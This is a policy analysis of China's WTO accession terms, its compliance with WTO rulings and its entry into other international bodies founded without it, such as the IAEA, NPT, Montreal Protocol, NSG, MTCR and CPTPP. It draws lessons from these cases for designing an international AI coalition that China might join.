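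China had to wait two years before retaliating against a limit on its exports if they had risen only relative to the importing country's production, and three years if they had risen in absolute terms. If a limit in one country diverted Chinese goods to another, the second country could impose limits of its own. Section 16 lasted 12 years, until December 2013. A separate safeguard for textiles ran to the end of 2008, and the special rules on subsidies had no end date.

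Section 18 required a review of China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review in the tenth year or earlier. Sixteen WTO committees and councils would each review compliance in their own subject, and the General Council would then review China's compliance overall. The WTO's ordinary reviews, which it does not use to enforce obligations, would have covered a trading power of China's size every four years. The United States had pressed hardest for the yearly reviews, but the first, in 2002, produced no recommendations.

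### Why China paid

The clearest benefit for China was more secure access to the American market. Under a 1974 US law, the Jackson-Vanik amendment, the president had to renew China's normal tariffs every year, and Congress could try to stop him. Each renewal gave American politicians a chance to attack China's conduct, and exporters could not be sure of next year's tariff. WTO membership gave Congress a strong reason to exempt China from the amendment, though it would not do so automatically.

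China also stood to gain in other markets. Its clothes and shoes faced tariffs as high as 23% in the EU and 49% in Australia, and membership would bring the average in developed countries down to 4.8%. In 1994 the World Bank estimated that better access abroad would raise Chinese exports by 38%. Bhala adds that China's leaders wanted other governments to accept the country as an equal. That helps explain why they worked so hard for founding membership, which brought few commercial benefits.

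Bhala suggests that Zhu and his allies may also have wanted membership as a way to reform state-owned companies, which took about 85% of bank loans and produced less than a third of China's output. Ministries and local governments protected these companies. A treaty would expose the companies to foreign competition and make it harder for the next government to restore their privileges. In an interview with the Asia Society, Barshefsky praised Zhu's determination in persuading his own government. She may have been flattering a counterpart who gave her most of what she wanted, but her account is consistent with what happened in April, when Zhu was ready to promise more than the ministries had approved. If reform was his aim, he wanted to make some of the changes that the Americans called concessions.

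Time was also short by the autumn of 1999. The WTO planned to start a new round of trade talks, which might make the terms of entry stricter again. An American presidential election was a year away, and both candidates might promise to be tougher on China. Foreign investment in China had fallen that year for the first time in two decades, which strengthened the case for reassuring investors. Bhala offers these as possible explanations for China's return to the negotiations, but no document from inside the leadership shows which mattered most.

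### What Washington wanted

American negotiators mainly wanted access to China's market. They pushed for the greatest concessions they could get, according to LSE (2020), a review of Blustein's book *Schism*. They had little to give up in return. The United States already charged China its normal tariffs, subject to yearly renewal, so it mostly gave up the power to threaten to withdraw them. It also agreed to end its textile quotas in 2005, although the American textile industry had asked for 2010 and warned that the earlier date would eliminate 154,500 jobs.

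In 1999 the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, studied the tariff and quota cuts that Zhu had offered in April. It predicted that they would have a negligible effect on the American economy as a whole and would widen the trade deficit with China. Exporters of grain, machinery and financial services had much more to gain than the average American, so they had reason to lobby for the deal.

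Politicians also hoped that trade would change China. Richard Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House of Representatives, argued that expanding trade would help spread democracy in China. Others expected a richer China with more ties abroad to be a less dangerous neighbour. In *Statement by Ms. Makiko Tanaka, Minister for Foreign Affairs, on China's Accession* (Tanaka 2001), Japan's government welcomed the end of the talks and made a narrower prediction, that membership would promote economic reform.

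## What does the WTO case teach about AI?

China's record in the WTO suggests that it will usually obey a specific rule it did not write, at least after a tribunal finds against it. The broader promises in its accession protocol changed the country much less than American politicians had hoped. AI rules would be harder to enforce than trade rules, because breaches are easier to hide and some of the damage may be permanent.

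### How China behaved as a member

A WTO member that suspects a breach must first ask the other country for consultations. If the two cannot settle, a panel of adjudicators hears the case. The loser has to change the policy that broke the rules, but it owes nothing for the harm the policy already caused. A country can therefore break a rule for three years, stop when it loses, and keep whatever it gained in the meantime.

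*World Trade Organization (WTO) Disputes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 65 disputes involving China between 2002 and 2019. China brought 21 of them and defended 44, and more than four-fifths were with the United States or the EU. By October 2021, members had filed 47 complaints against China, covering only 34 matters because several members often object to the same policy. China had settled 15 of the matters and changed its policies, at least in part, after rulings on another 12. Six were still in progress and one had lapsed.

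*China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018) lists what China did after each ruling. Six of the cases show the range of China's responses.

| Subject | WTO adopted the ruling | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| Extra charge on imported car parts | January 2009 | Repealed it by the end of August 2009 |
| Limits on importing books, films and music | January 2010 | Changed most of the rules by April 2011; kept two and let in more American films instead |
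| Export limits on raw materials | February 2012 | Removed them by December 2012 |
| Barriers to foreign payment-card companies | August 2012 | Repealed several rules in 2013, but accepted no foreign applications until June 2017 |
| Duties on American chicken | September 2013 | Adjusted them in 2014, lost again, and removed them by February 2018 |
| Export limits on rare earths | August 2014 | Removed them by May 2015 |

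In four of the six cases, China made most of the changes within about fifteen months. But the payment companies won in 2012, and by March 2018 China had still not approved any of their applications.

Wu, a Harvard law professor, writes in *The "China, Inc." Challenge to Global Trade Governance* (2016) that China has willingly complied with WTO rulings against it, while CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* calls its compliance "mixed". Lester and Zhu list two formal complaints that China ignored a ruling, both from the United States in 2014, so Wu is wrong that there were none in China's first fourteen years as a member. His description fits the laws that China repealed, but what foreign companies could actually do changed more slowly, which fits CSIS's description.

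Membership also gave China a way to challenge the countries that had set its entry terms. In 2014, China won two appeals over duties that the US Commerce Department had imposed on Chinese goods.

### The rare earths case

Rare earths are metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China produces most of the world's supply. On 13 March 2012 the United States asked for consultations over Chinese limits on exporting rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. The request covered more than 30 Chinese measures and at least 212 customs categories, according to USTR's *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*. The EU and Japan also filed complaints.

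China taxed and capped exports of these metals and restricted which companies could sell them abroad. Such limits tend to raise prices for foreign manufacturers and lower them for Chinese ones. China replied that it was conserving scarce resources and protecting the environment, aims for which GATT allows exceptions.

The panel ruled against China in March 2014, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the decision on 7 August, Mondaq reports. China lost on the export taxes because it had promised to abolish nearly all such taxes in the protocol that set its entry terms, and the tribunals held that GATT's environmental exceptions did not cover that promise. WTO members may generally tax their exports, so a founding member could have charged the same taxes lawfully.

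The export caps broke rules that bind every WTO member. China could invoke exceptions to defend the caps, but the adjudicators did not accept that the exceptions justified them. The conservation argument is weak because an export cap alone does not limit how much of the metal Chinese factories use.

By May 2015, 38 months after the American complaint, China had ended the caps and taxes and revised its export licences. It faced no penalty for the delay. A year later the United States and the EU had to complain again about similar limits on materials such as cobalt, graphite and tin. China soon removed those too. But each ruling applied only to the measures in that case, so China could try the same policy on other metals.

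The ruling did not make other countries less dependent on Chinese metals, a dependence that Pax Silica's members are still trying to reduce.

### The quarrel over section 15

Section 15 of the protocol let other members disregard China's prices in dumping cases. China believed this permission ended on 11 December 2016. The United States and the EU kept using it, and China began cases against both immediately after that date.

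The dispute arose from the drafting. Section 15(a) began by requiring investigators to use either Chinese prices or another method, then gave two rules for choosing. If producers clearly showed that their industry worked under market conditions, investigators had to use Chinese prices. If they could not, investigators could use another method. The expiry clause ended only the second rule.

China argued that without the second rule, nobody was allowed to set its prices aside. The United States and the EU argued that the opening sentence still allowed another method, and that only the burden of proof had changed, so investigators would now have to show that market conditions were missing. In the earlier example of a bicycle that sells for $50 both in China and abroad, China's reading would mean no duty, while the American and European reading could still produce a duty of 40%.

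The history of the negotiations favours China. China first rejected the special method as discriminatory, Washington insisted on it, and they compromised on a fifteen-year limit. The protocol does not make the expiry depend on China becoming a market economy, though Washington later maintained that everyone had expected this to happen by then.

China still seems to have lost. In June 2019 it asked the panel in the EU case to stop work before the ruling became public. *China Pulls WTO Suit over Claim to Be a Market Economy* (Miles, 2019) quotes an unnamed trade official who said that China had lost so much that it did not want the world to see the panel's reasoning. *China loses WTO dispute against EU for market economy status* (Business Insider India, 2020) reports that the panel's authority lapsed on 15 June 2020, after China had gone a year without asking it to resume. China did not pursue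 the American case either. No published ruling settles which reading was right, and the EU and the United States kept their duties.

### Was it a mistake to let China in?

In January 2018 USTR told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry into the WTO on terms that failed to produce an open, market-oriented trade regime. The next administration, from the other party, was almost as critical. Its trade representative, Katherine Tai, said that after 23 years as a member China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" to its economy (USTR 2025).

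USTR mainly blames China's state-led economy, not broken rules. *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, in which the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarizes one annual report, quotes USTR as attributing the "vast majority of the harm" to that economy. The executive summary of USTR's latest report, *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), lists four responses: domestic trade tools, domestic manufacturing, talks with Beijing and work with like-minded partners. WTO cases appear only later, in a section on enforcement.

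China now also publishes a yearly report on American compliance. When the 2025 edition came out, MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, accused Washington of "trade bullying" and double standards on industrial policy.

Wu agrees with USTR that WTO rules do not fit China's economy, but he faults the negotiators less because much of the system he calls "China, Inc." did not exist in its present form in 2001. Private companies now drive much of China's growth, while the Communist Party influences business through channels that may bypass the government. WTO subsidy rules apply to the state and to bodies acting for it, but they do not make clear how to treat a private company whose executives have informal ties to the Party.

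Wu argues that the WTO copes well when a Chinese policy resembles something other countries have done, such as an export tax, but struggles where its rules are vague or where rich countries chose to leave a subject out. Blustein (2017), in *China in the WTO Dock*, reaches a similar conclusion from two cases. The tribunals handled one readily, but the other raised doubts about whether the rules covered the worst practices. Gao (2021), in *WTO Reform and China*, disputes part of this account and argues that most of the problems are not new.

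USTR's verdict also depends on what would have happened if China had stayed outside the WTO. China would probably have kept exporting at the normal tariffs most countries already charged it, without a tribunal that could order it to drop its export taxes. Members also have not used all the powers they bargained for. By 2021 none had brought a case under China's promises on market pricing and state companies. Such a case would need evidence of how officials influence companies, which is hard to get, but it is still difficult to call these promises useless when nobody has tried to enforce them.

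### Giving up special treatment in 2025

The argument over whether China counts as a developing country continued for more than two decades after the entry talks ended. The WTO doesn't define the term, so members decide for themselves whether to claim the status. China received few of the privileges of that status when it joined, but later asked for flexibility in talks on subjects such as farming and fishing subsidies. The practice "rankled" Washington, in the words of Bloomberg's *China to stop claiming special WTO benefits that rankled U.S* (2025).

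On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations, according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO*. China kept the privileges it already had and still calls itself a developing country. In *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, Lenk, an adviser at Sweden's trade agency, describes what China gave up as a tactical advantage. He suggests that Beijing wanted to ease Western criticism and look constructive while the WTO was in crisis, without alienating poorer countries.

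The United States had been pressing this point since at least 1994. China gave way when the concession applied only to future agreements, which WTO members rarely conclude, and China could present the decision as its own.

### How far AI resembles trade

In 2001 the WTO's founders could offer China a large prize, secure access to their markets, while giving up little themselves. An AI club's most attractive prize would be advanced chips, which the United States, its leading member, withholds from China. China could use the chips to train models that compete with American ones or serve its army, so many in Washington would consider it dangerous to supply them. The chips would also become a weaker incentive as Chinese chipmakers improved, whereas access to foreign markets became more valuable as Chinese exports grew.

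The other possible prizes are easier to give but less tempting. China has little need for American models. Information about accidents and dangerous capabilities would be more useful to it, but it should get some of that through its incident-warning channel with Washington without becoming a member.

China was also a smaller power in trade then than it is in AI now. Wu puts its share of world trade at 3% in 2000, while the UN panel estimates that it has about 15% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. These figures measure different things, but China could not have built a rival to the WTO then, and it has already founded WAICO. By 2013 it had become the largest trading nation, but it was still trading under terms its partners had negotiated when it was a modest exporter. The terms for joining an AI coalition could go out of date faster.

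The WTO's timetable would be far too slow for frontier AI. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If that trend continued through fifteen years of talks, a computing limit set at the start would by the end allow models as capable as those that once needed 14 million times the limit. The trend may well not last that long, but the rare earths case alone took long enough for a thirtyfold fall at that rate.

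Breaches of trade rules usually come to light because someone loses money. An exporter charged a new tax knows the same day and complains to a government. If a Chinese company secretly trained a forbidden model, no foreign business would be charged anything, and other governments might learn of it only when the model was in use. Inspectors would have to look for the chips and electricity used in training.

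Even in trade, some breaches leave little evidence. During a dispute with Australia around 2020, Chinese officials reportedly told state-owned importers to stop buying Australian coal, without issuing an order that Australia could challenge. This problem would be more common with AI rules. The rules could at least avoid Wu's puzzle about which companies belong to the state by making each government responsible for every large training run on its territory, whoever conducts it.

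A club also needs an enforcement system that its founders cannot shut down. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear cases. A country that loses before a panel can now block the ruling by filing an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear. China has done this too, after a panel upheld American limits on its solar products. If Washington could stop an AI body's inspectors from working, the body would offer China little protection, and other members would have no remedy if China broke the rules.

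Reformers within China made a large difference in the 1990s, when Zhu Rongji wanted outside pressure on state companies and ministries. Later WTO disputes followed the same pattern. China readily gave up tax rebates for chipmakers and subsidies for makers of wind-power equipment, and losing them did little harm to its industrial plans. It held out over film imports, where the state companies that controlled the trade resisted. Chinese officials who already wanted limits on AI developers might likewise welcome outside pressure from a treaty. But their task would be harder than Zhu's, because he could promise that reform would make China richer, while they would be asking the country to limit frontier training and give up some growth and power for safety.

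The greatest difference between the trade cases and AI is that a late ruling could repair less of the harm in AI. When China removed its limits on rare earths, foreign manufacturers could buy them again, although nobody refunded what they had overpaid. Sometimes the advantage gained from a breach lasted. The car parts dispute took about three and a half years, and by the time China dropped the extra charge, its car industry was the second largest in the world by output. A model trained in breach of an AI treaty would be even harder to undo, because the developer could copy it in secret and inspectors could never be sure that every copy was gone. If the model caused a catastrophe, an order to stop training would come too late, so inspectors would have to catch a forbidden training run before it finished.

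### Which lessons carry over

China's WTO accession protocol shows that Beijing can accept unequal terms. But it accepted them in return for benefits that mattered to much of its economy, under a premier who wanted many of the changes, and with no rival organisation to turn to. An AI coalition that offered China advanced chips might reproduce the first condition, but one that offered only a say in testing standards would not.

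The section 15 dispute may also have made China harder to bring into an AI treaty. Chinese negotiators accepted a discriminatory rule because they thought it would last fifteen years, but the United States and the EU continued to apply it afterward. China would have good reason to refuse temporary discrimination in an AI treaty, or to demand that the text state exactly what happens on the day it ends.

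Open-ended entry terms probably lengthened the WTO talks, as the growing demands over foreign banking suggest. But political crises, from Tiananmen to the embassy bombing, also account for some of the fifteen years. Fixing the terms in advance would have prevented new demands, but not the delays caused by these crises. In AI, open-ended terms would change faster, since each new generation of models would give the founders something else to ask for.

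The WTO case most strongly supports the conclusion that joining an institution does not settle later disputes. It also indicates which promises hold up best. China kept its promise on export taxes because a tribunal could compare the text with a published tax rate. A cap on the computation used in any training run could work similarly if inspectors could measure it. A duty to develop AI "responsibly" would be more like China's promise to let markets set prices, and members would probably still be disputing its meaning fifteen years later.

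## How has China fared with other clubs founded without it?

China has usually been able to join international bodies that other states founded, except where any member could refuse it and some members distrusted it. The table below covers nine such bodies, excluding the WTO. China joined five, applied to two without success and chose to stay out of two. It joined the IAEA less than four months after applying. Its application to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group that limits missile exports, has been pending since 2004.

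| Body | Who wrote the rules | How newcomers get in | What China gained or could gain | Result | What probably decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | United States and its allies | Open to members of the UN's telecommunications agency | Satellite links and some votes | Joined in 1977 | Taiwan's loss of China's seats |
| IAEA, 1957 | Twelve states, including the Soviet Union, then a larger conference | Board recommendation and a majority vote | Nuclear technology and a lasting Board seat | Joined in 1984, under four months after applying | China's own decision to apply, once Taiwan was out |
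| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mainly industrialised countries, under the UN | Open to all states | Money and extra time | Joined in 1991 | Payment, backed by trade limits |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Mainly the United States and the Soviet Union | Open to all states | Recognition as a nuclear-weapon state | Joined in 1992 | China's change of policy, made easier by its status |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1970s | Seven exporters, including the Soviet Union | Consensus | Recognition and a veto over later applicants | Joined in 2004, four months after applying | Trust in its new export rules |
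| MTCR, 1987 | The G7 countries | Consensus | Recognition and perhaps space technology | Still outside after 22 years | Distrust of its missile exports |
| CPTPP trade pact, 2018 | Eleven Pacific countries, using a text negotiated with the United States | Consensus | Better access to members' markets | Still outside after five years | Distrust, Taiwan and American pressure |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Council of Europe members and four other countries | Invitation, with every party's consent | Help with cybercrime investigations | Never applied | Objections to the rules and their origin |
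| Hague Code, 2002 | Missile-exporting countries, then a wider group | Open to all states | Advance notice of missile launches | Never joined | Secrecy about its missiles |

### Taiwan and the China seat

Until the 1970s, the Nationalist government in Taiwan held China's place in most international bodies. Country Studies' *China's Role in International Organizations* attributes Beijing's absence to its junior position in the Soviet alliance and to American opposition after the Korean War. When twelve governments drafted the IAEA's Statute in 1956, they repeatedly discussed which Chinese government to invite to the founding conference. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia argued for Beijing, according to Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026), but Taipei got the seat.

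On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised Beijing's representatives as the only legitimate ones for China and expelled Taiwan's, as The China Project's *When the PRC won the ‘China’ seat at the UN* (2020) recounts. Taiwan left the IAEA the same year. Other UN agencies followed the Assembly's decision, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 1972.

Any ITU member could join Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as his model, so once Beijing held the ITU seat, it did not need Washington's permission to join. China joined in August 1977. It declared at the time that the signatures of the "Chiang clique" on the Intelsat agreements were "illegal and null and void", according to a Dutch government database, Verdragenbank's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*.

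China also benefited from arriving late. Forethought reports that under Intelsat's 1964 interim agreements, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and all newcomers together could never have more than 17%. The founders had accepted these terms to move quickly, on condition that they would negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and ended an American company's management of the system by 1979.

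China therefore joined on better terms than a latecomer could have had in the 1960s, and the existing members had negotiated those terms. Votes still depended on how much each country used the satellites, so China, which made few international calls, would have had little influence.

China had no good alternative to Intelsat. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, and Beijing and Moscow were already enemies. The Soviet Union itself used Intelsat's satellites and sent observers to its meetings without becoming an owner, according to *Soviet Space Cooperation*.

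Beijing did not always require Taiwan to leave first. When China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it declared Taiwan's 1970 ratification void, while Washington went on treating Taiwan as bound by the treaty. Beijing and Washington could tolerate this disagreement because the treaty has no council or budget of its own, and so no seat for Taipei to occupy.

The IAEA also kept inspecting Taiwan's nuclear facilities after Taiwan left. Its inspectors work under an agreement linked to an older one between Taipei and Washington, as Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission explains on its *IAEA* page. An AI body that tracked advanced chips would similarly need access to Taiwan's factories. The IAEA's arrangement suggests inspectors could have this access without Taiwan holding a seat, though Taiwan matters far more to chipmaking than it ever did to nuclear power.

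### A place suited to China's rank

The Non-Proliferation Treaty comes closest to having held a seat open for China from the start. It forbids most members to acquire nuclear weapons but makes an exception for "nuclear-weapon states", which Article IX defines as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it already qualified when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, although it had not helped draft the text and publicly condemned it.

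The drafters wanted to close the list after the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons, not to do China a favour. But the definition gave China almost everything it could have asked for. China could join without a vote, keep its weapons and avoid the compulsory inspections that other members faced. Like the other four nuclear-weapon states, it can also veto amendments. In return, it had to promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

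The reserved status meant China would give up little by joining, but it still waited almost 24 years. For much of that time, it described the treaty as a way for the superpowers to preserve their monopoly. It announced that it would join in August 1991, two months after France, the other nuclear power outside the treaty, did the same. China was also trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen killings.

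China's earlier nuclear tests earned it a better position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Forethought's draft treaty on AGI could count a country's earlier training runs against it. The drawback of rewarding past tests was that other countries could see that getting the bomb early had paid off. An AI treaty that gave special rights to countries with frontier models by a future date would encourage a race to train them. A cutoff date in the past, as in the nuclear treaty, would avoid this.

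China entered the IAEA more easily. Its application, a letter of 14 September 1983, contained only a request to join and a promise to obey the Statute. The Board found China "able and willing" on 6 October and recommended approval, according to the IAEA's *Application for Membership of the Agency* (1983). China became a member on 1 January 1984. No single government could have blocked its entry, and nobody made China open its nuclear facilities first. Its agreement on inspections took effect in September 1989, more than five years after it joined, according to IAEA records.

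To make room for China, the Board agreed in June 1984 "unanimously and even without any discussion" to recommend an extra seat among those it gives to countries advanced in nuclear technology. The amendment adding the seat did not take effect until 1990, but China has sat on the Board since 1984.

Developing countries were meanwhile having much less success with the same Board. Since 1977, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states had been asking for a few more elected seats. Africa then had 25 of the 109 member states (23%) but 15% of the Board's seats. In 1999 the members adopted an amendment to enlarge the Board, but it needs acceptance by two-thirds of them to take effect. Mayhew counts 68 acceptances by 2025, when 120 were needed. The existing governors had quickly given a seat to China, which had a large nuclear programme, while many countries with smaller programmes had nothing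 to bargain with.

China also had practical reasons to apply to the IAEA in 1983. It was planning its first nuclear power stations and wanted foreign technology. Country Studies lists prestige, aid and access to technology among the reasons Beijing valued membership of such bodies in general. An AI body that kept advanced chips from China would withhold the kind of benefit that made the IAEA attractive.

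### Paying China to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators. China and India stayed out at first. Industrialised countries had caused most of the damage, and poor countries did not want to pay for more expensive substitutes just as their people were beginning to buy refrigerators.

Members had good reason to want China in. The Protocol allowed developing countries to use up to 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year and gave them ten more years to make the cuts. With about 1.1 billion people, China could have used 330,000 tonnes a year under that allowance, at a time when the world produced roughly a million tonnes of CFCs. Outside the treaty, it would have faced no limit, and its growth could have cancelled out much of the members' cuts.

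At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more, meant mainly for China and India, if more countries joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later. China later became the fund's largest recipient.

The fund's rules also protect the countries receiving the money. Developing and industrialised countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. If the members cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority within each group. Donors therefore cannot rewrite the terms alone, which answers Nordhaus's worry that a majority might vote to take a member's share.

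Besides the money, the treaty's trade limits gave China a reason to join. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and they also planned to ban products containing them. A Chinese company hoping to export refrigerators would have lost customers if China had stayed out. It is hard to say whether China would have joined for the fund alone or the trade limits alone, but the timing suggests that the fund mattered. China had refused to join when the treaty contained only the trade limits and the extra time, and it joined within a year of the promise of money.

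A similar bargain would be harder to strike for AI. The fund paid for a known switch from one chemical to another, and China could still make refrigerators. If a coalition asked China to stop training frontier models, no payment for new equipment would replace what it gave up. The fund is a better guide to smaller requests, such as security or safety testing at Chinese data centres, which a coalition could pay for.

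Other countries could also check China's compliance from outside. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had unexpectedly risen, and the following year they traced much of the increase to eastern China using gas that had drifted to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. A secret AI training run would release nothing comparable for neighbouring countries to measure.

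### Two applications in 2004

China applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) on 26 January 2004 and began talks about joining the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 10 February, according to Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. Both groups started without China and admit members by consensus. In each, exporting countries agree informally on what they will refuse to sell, so that one country does not supply what another has denied. The NSG accepted China in May, but the MTCR did not admit it when it met in October.

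The two decisions came so close together that they make an unusually good comparison. The Chinese government and the American administration were the same for both. Taiwan's status was not an obstacle in either group, and neither group offered to pay China. The admission rule was also the same, so something else must explain the results.

China had prepared for both applications. In a December 2003 policy paper, it promised to replace case-by-case administrative controls on exports with a system based on law, according to Lucas's *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*. It had gone at least as far with missiles. In November 2000 it pledged not to help any country develop nuclear-capable missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and in August 2002 it issued export rules that mirrored the MTCR's guidelines. The MTCR's representatives were largely satisfied with China's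 control lists, according to the Danish research institute DIIS.

The members doubted whether China would enforce these rules. *Missile Regime Puts Off China*, in Arms Control Today, quotes a US official as saying of the Chinese, "They're not there yet." In the weeks before the October meeting, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies and accused one of them, Xinshidai, of spreading missile technology. Beijing rejected the accusations. *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021) finds substantial evidence that Chinese entities had sent missile technology to countries including Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. It also finds that most recorded direct transfers after 1994 stayed within the MTCR's formal limits, so part of the dispute was over components and technical help.

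Distrust was probably only part of the explanation. China's absence from the NSG had been more awkward because, until it joined, it was the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states outside the group. It had no comparable status among missile powers. Joining the MTCR might also have given China easier access to other countries' space technology. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* notes that membership could give China the right to take part in joint projects, and argues that admitting it would reinforce its recent improvements and prevent backsliding. A government that feared Chinese missiles would have seen the same access as a reason to refuse.

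The MTCR turned down ten other countries besides China that year, including Romania and Kazakhstan. At the next annual meeting, in September 2005, members avoided discussing China's application, according to SpaceNews. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page last updated by April 2026, still describes the application as under review.

The refusal seems to have damaged China's opinion of the MTCR. Bondaz and colleagues write that between 2006 and 2013, Chinese academics argued for stronger export controls at home, partly to win international respect. But other Chinese scholars grew cynical. Ren Yuanzhe of China's Foreign Affairs University wrote in 2012 that the MTCR mainly served Western countries, especially the United States. The Chinese government kept up a dialogue with the members and continued to say that it had drawn its own rules from the MTCR's, so it was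 at least officially following guidelines that it had no say in changing.

Sceptics can also cite the NSG case. In 2010 China confirmed that it would supply two more reactors to Pakistan, although the NSG's guidelines require buyers to allow inspection of all their nuclear facilities and Pakistan does not. China argued that a deal made before it joined covered the reactors, and the United States disagreed. No court could settle the dispute, and because China was now a member, the others needed its agreement to change the rules.

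Because the NSG admits members by consensus, China could then block later applicants. When India applied in 2016, China opposed it, saying that India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India joined the MTCR, which China also wants to join, the same year. Each country can now keep the other out of a club, so China would need India's consent to enter the MTCR even if Washington came to support its bid.

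### The queue for the trans-Pacific pact

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) is a trade agreement among twelve countries, including Japan, Australia, Canada, Mexico, Vietnam and Britain. It grew out of an American-led pact that many people saw as a counterweight to China (AsiaOne, *Pacific trade bloc, ASEAN meet in Vietnam*, 2026). President Trump withdrew the United States from that pact in 2017, and the eleven remaining countries signed a revised version in March 2018.

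China applied to join the CPTPP on 16 September 2021, and Taiwan applied six days later. Formal negotiations cannot begin until the members agree by consensus to set up a working group for the applicant. By November 2026 they had not agreed to one for either. *The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2026), a briefing from Canada's Library of Parliament, gives most of the dates below.

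| Applicant | Applied | Working group | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | February 2021 | June 2021 | Member since December 2024 |
| China | September 2021 | None | Waiting |
| Taiwan | September 2021 | None | Waiting |
| Ecuador | December 2021 | None | Waiting |
| Costa Rica | August 2022 | November 2024 | Largely finished negotiating, then declined to sign |
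| Uruguay | December 2022 | November 2025 | Negotiating |
| Ukraine | May 2023 | None | Waiting |
| Indonesia | September 2024 | November 2026 | About to negotiate |
| Philippines | August 2025 | November 2026 | About to negotiate |
| United Arab Emirates | August 2025 | November 2026 | About to negotiate |
| Argentina | June 2026 | None | Waiting |

Five countries that applied after China have therefore moved ahead of it. Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the members agreed to open talks with the three most recent, Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and to finish Uruguay's soon. The Emirates had waited 15 months for a working group, while China had been waiting for more than five years. Costa Rica could have become the second country to join after the founding, but it told the members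 in November that it would not sign, according to La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión*.

The members have never formally rejected China. They use what they call the Auckland Principles to assess whether an applicant can meet the pact's high standards, has kept its existing trade commitments, and accepts that members decide by consensus. In November 2025 ministers named Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates as in line with these principles. Their next statement, which Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade published in June as *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* (2026), does not mention China.

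Beijing says it is willing and ready to meet the CPTPP's standards, according to Yicai Global's *China Says CPTPP Accession Would Boost Member Economies and Global Trade*. Some members have reason to doubt this. The pact limits both help for state-owned companies and restrictions on moving data across borders, and both limits would affect how China runs its economy. China's WTO record also bears directly on the second principle, and China's supporters and critics can each cite cases from it. China's political system is probably not the obstacle, because Vietnam is a founding member and the Emirates have just reached the negotiating stage.

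The United States, which left before the pact began, may still influence whether the CPTPP admits China. Its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico can end if one of them makes a trade agreement with a country that has a non-market economy. Both are CPTPP members and depend heavily on the American market. Because admission requires consensus, either could block China if it decided that admitting it was not worth the risk. Washington could have the same kind of influence over an AI coalition that its allies founded without it, since many of them rely on American chips and models.

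Taiwan's application also makes the decision harder. China could veto Taiwan if it joined first, and Beijing would be furious with every member that agreed to admit Taiwan first. GATT's members avoided this problem by agreeing to admit China first, but the CPTPP's members have made no such arrangement. Taiwan applied under the name of a customs territory, as it had to the WTO, so it is not asking for recognition as a state. Focus Taiwan (2025) reported that Taiwan's foreign ministry accused the members in November 2025 of "succumbing to political pressure". The members avoid choosing between the two applications by acting on neither.

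No one outside the negotiations can tell how much each of these reasons matters. Ecuador and Ukraine have also waited for years, which suggests that slow officials and limited interest in new talks explain some of the delay. But members took up three newer applications in a single day.

### When China preferred other rules

China did not try to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that requires its members to outlaw hacking and help one another obtain electronic evidence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, drafted it with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. A country that did not help draft it needs an invitation to join, which every existing party must approve.

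Chinese officials objected that a mainly European group had written rules for the world, and argued for a UN treaty instead. They also regarded Article 32 as an intrusion on sovereignty. It lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without asking its government, if someone with the legal authority to disclose the data agrees.

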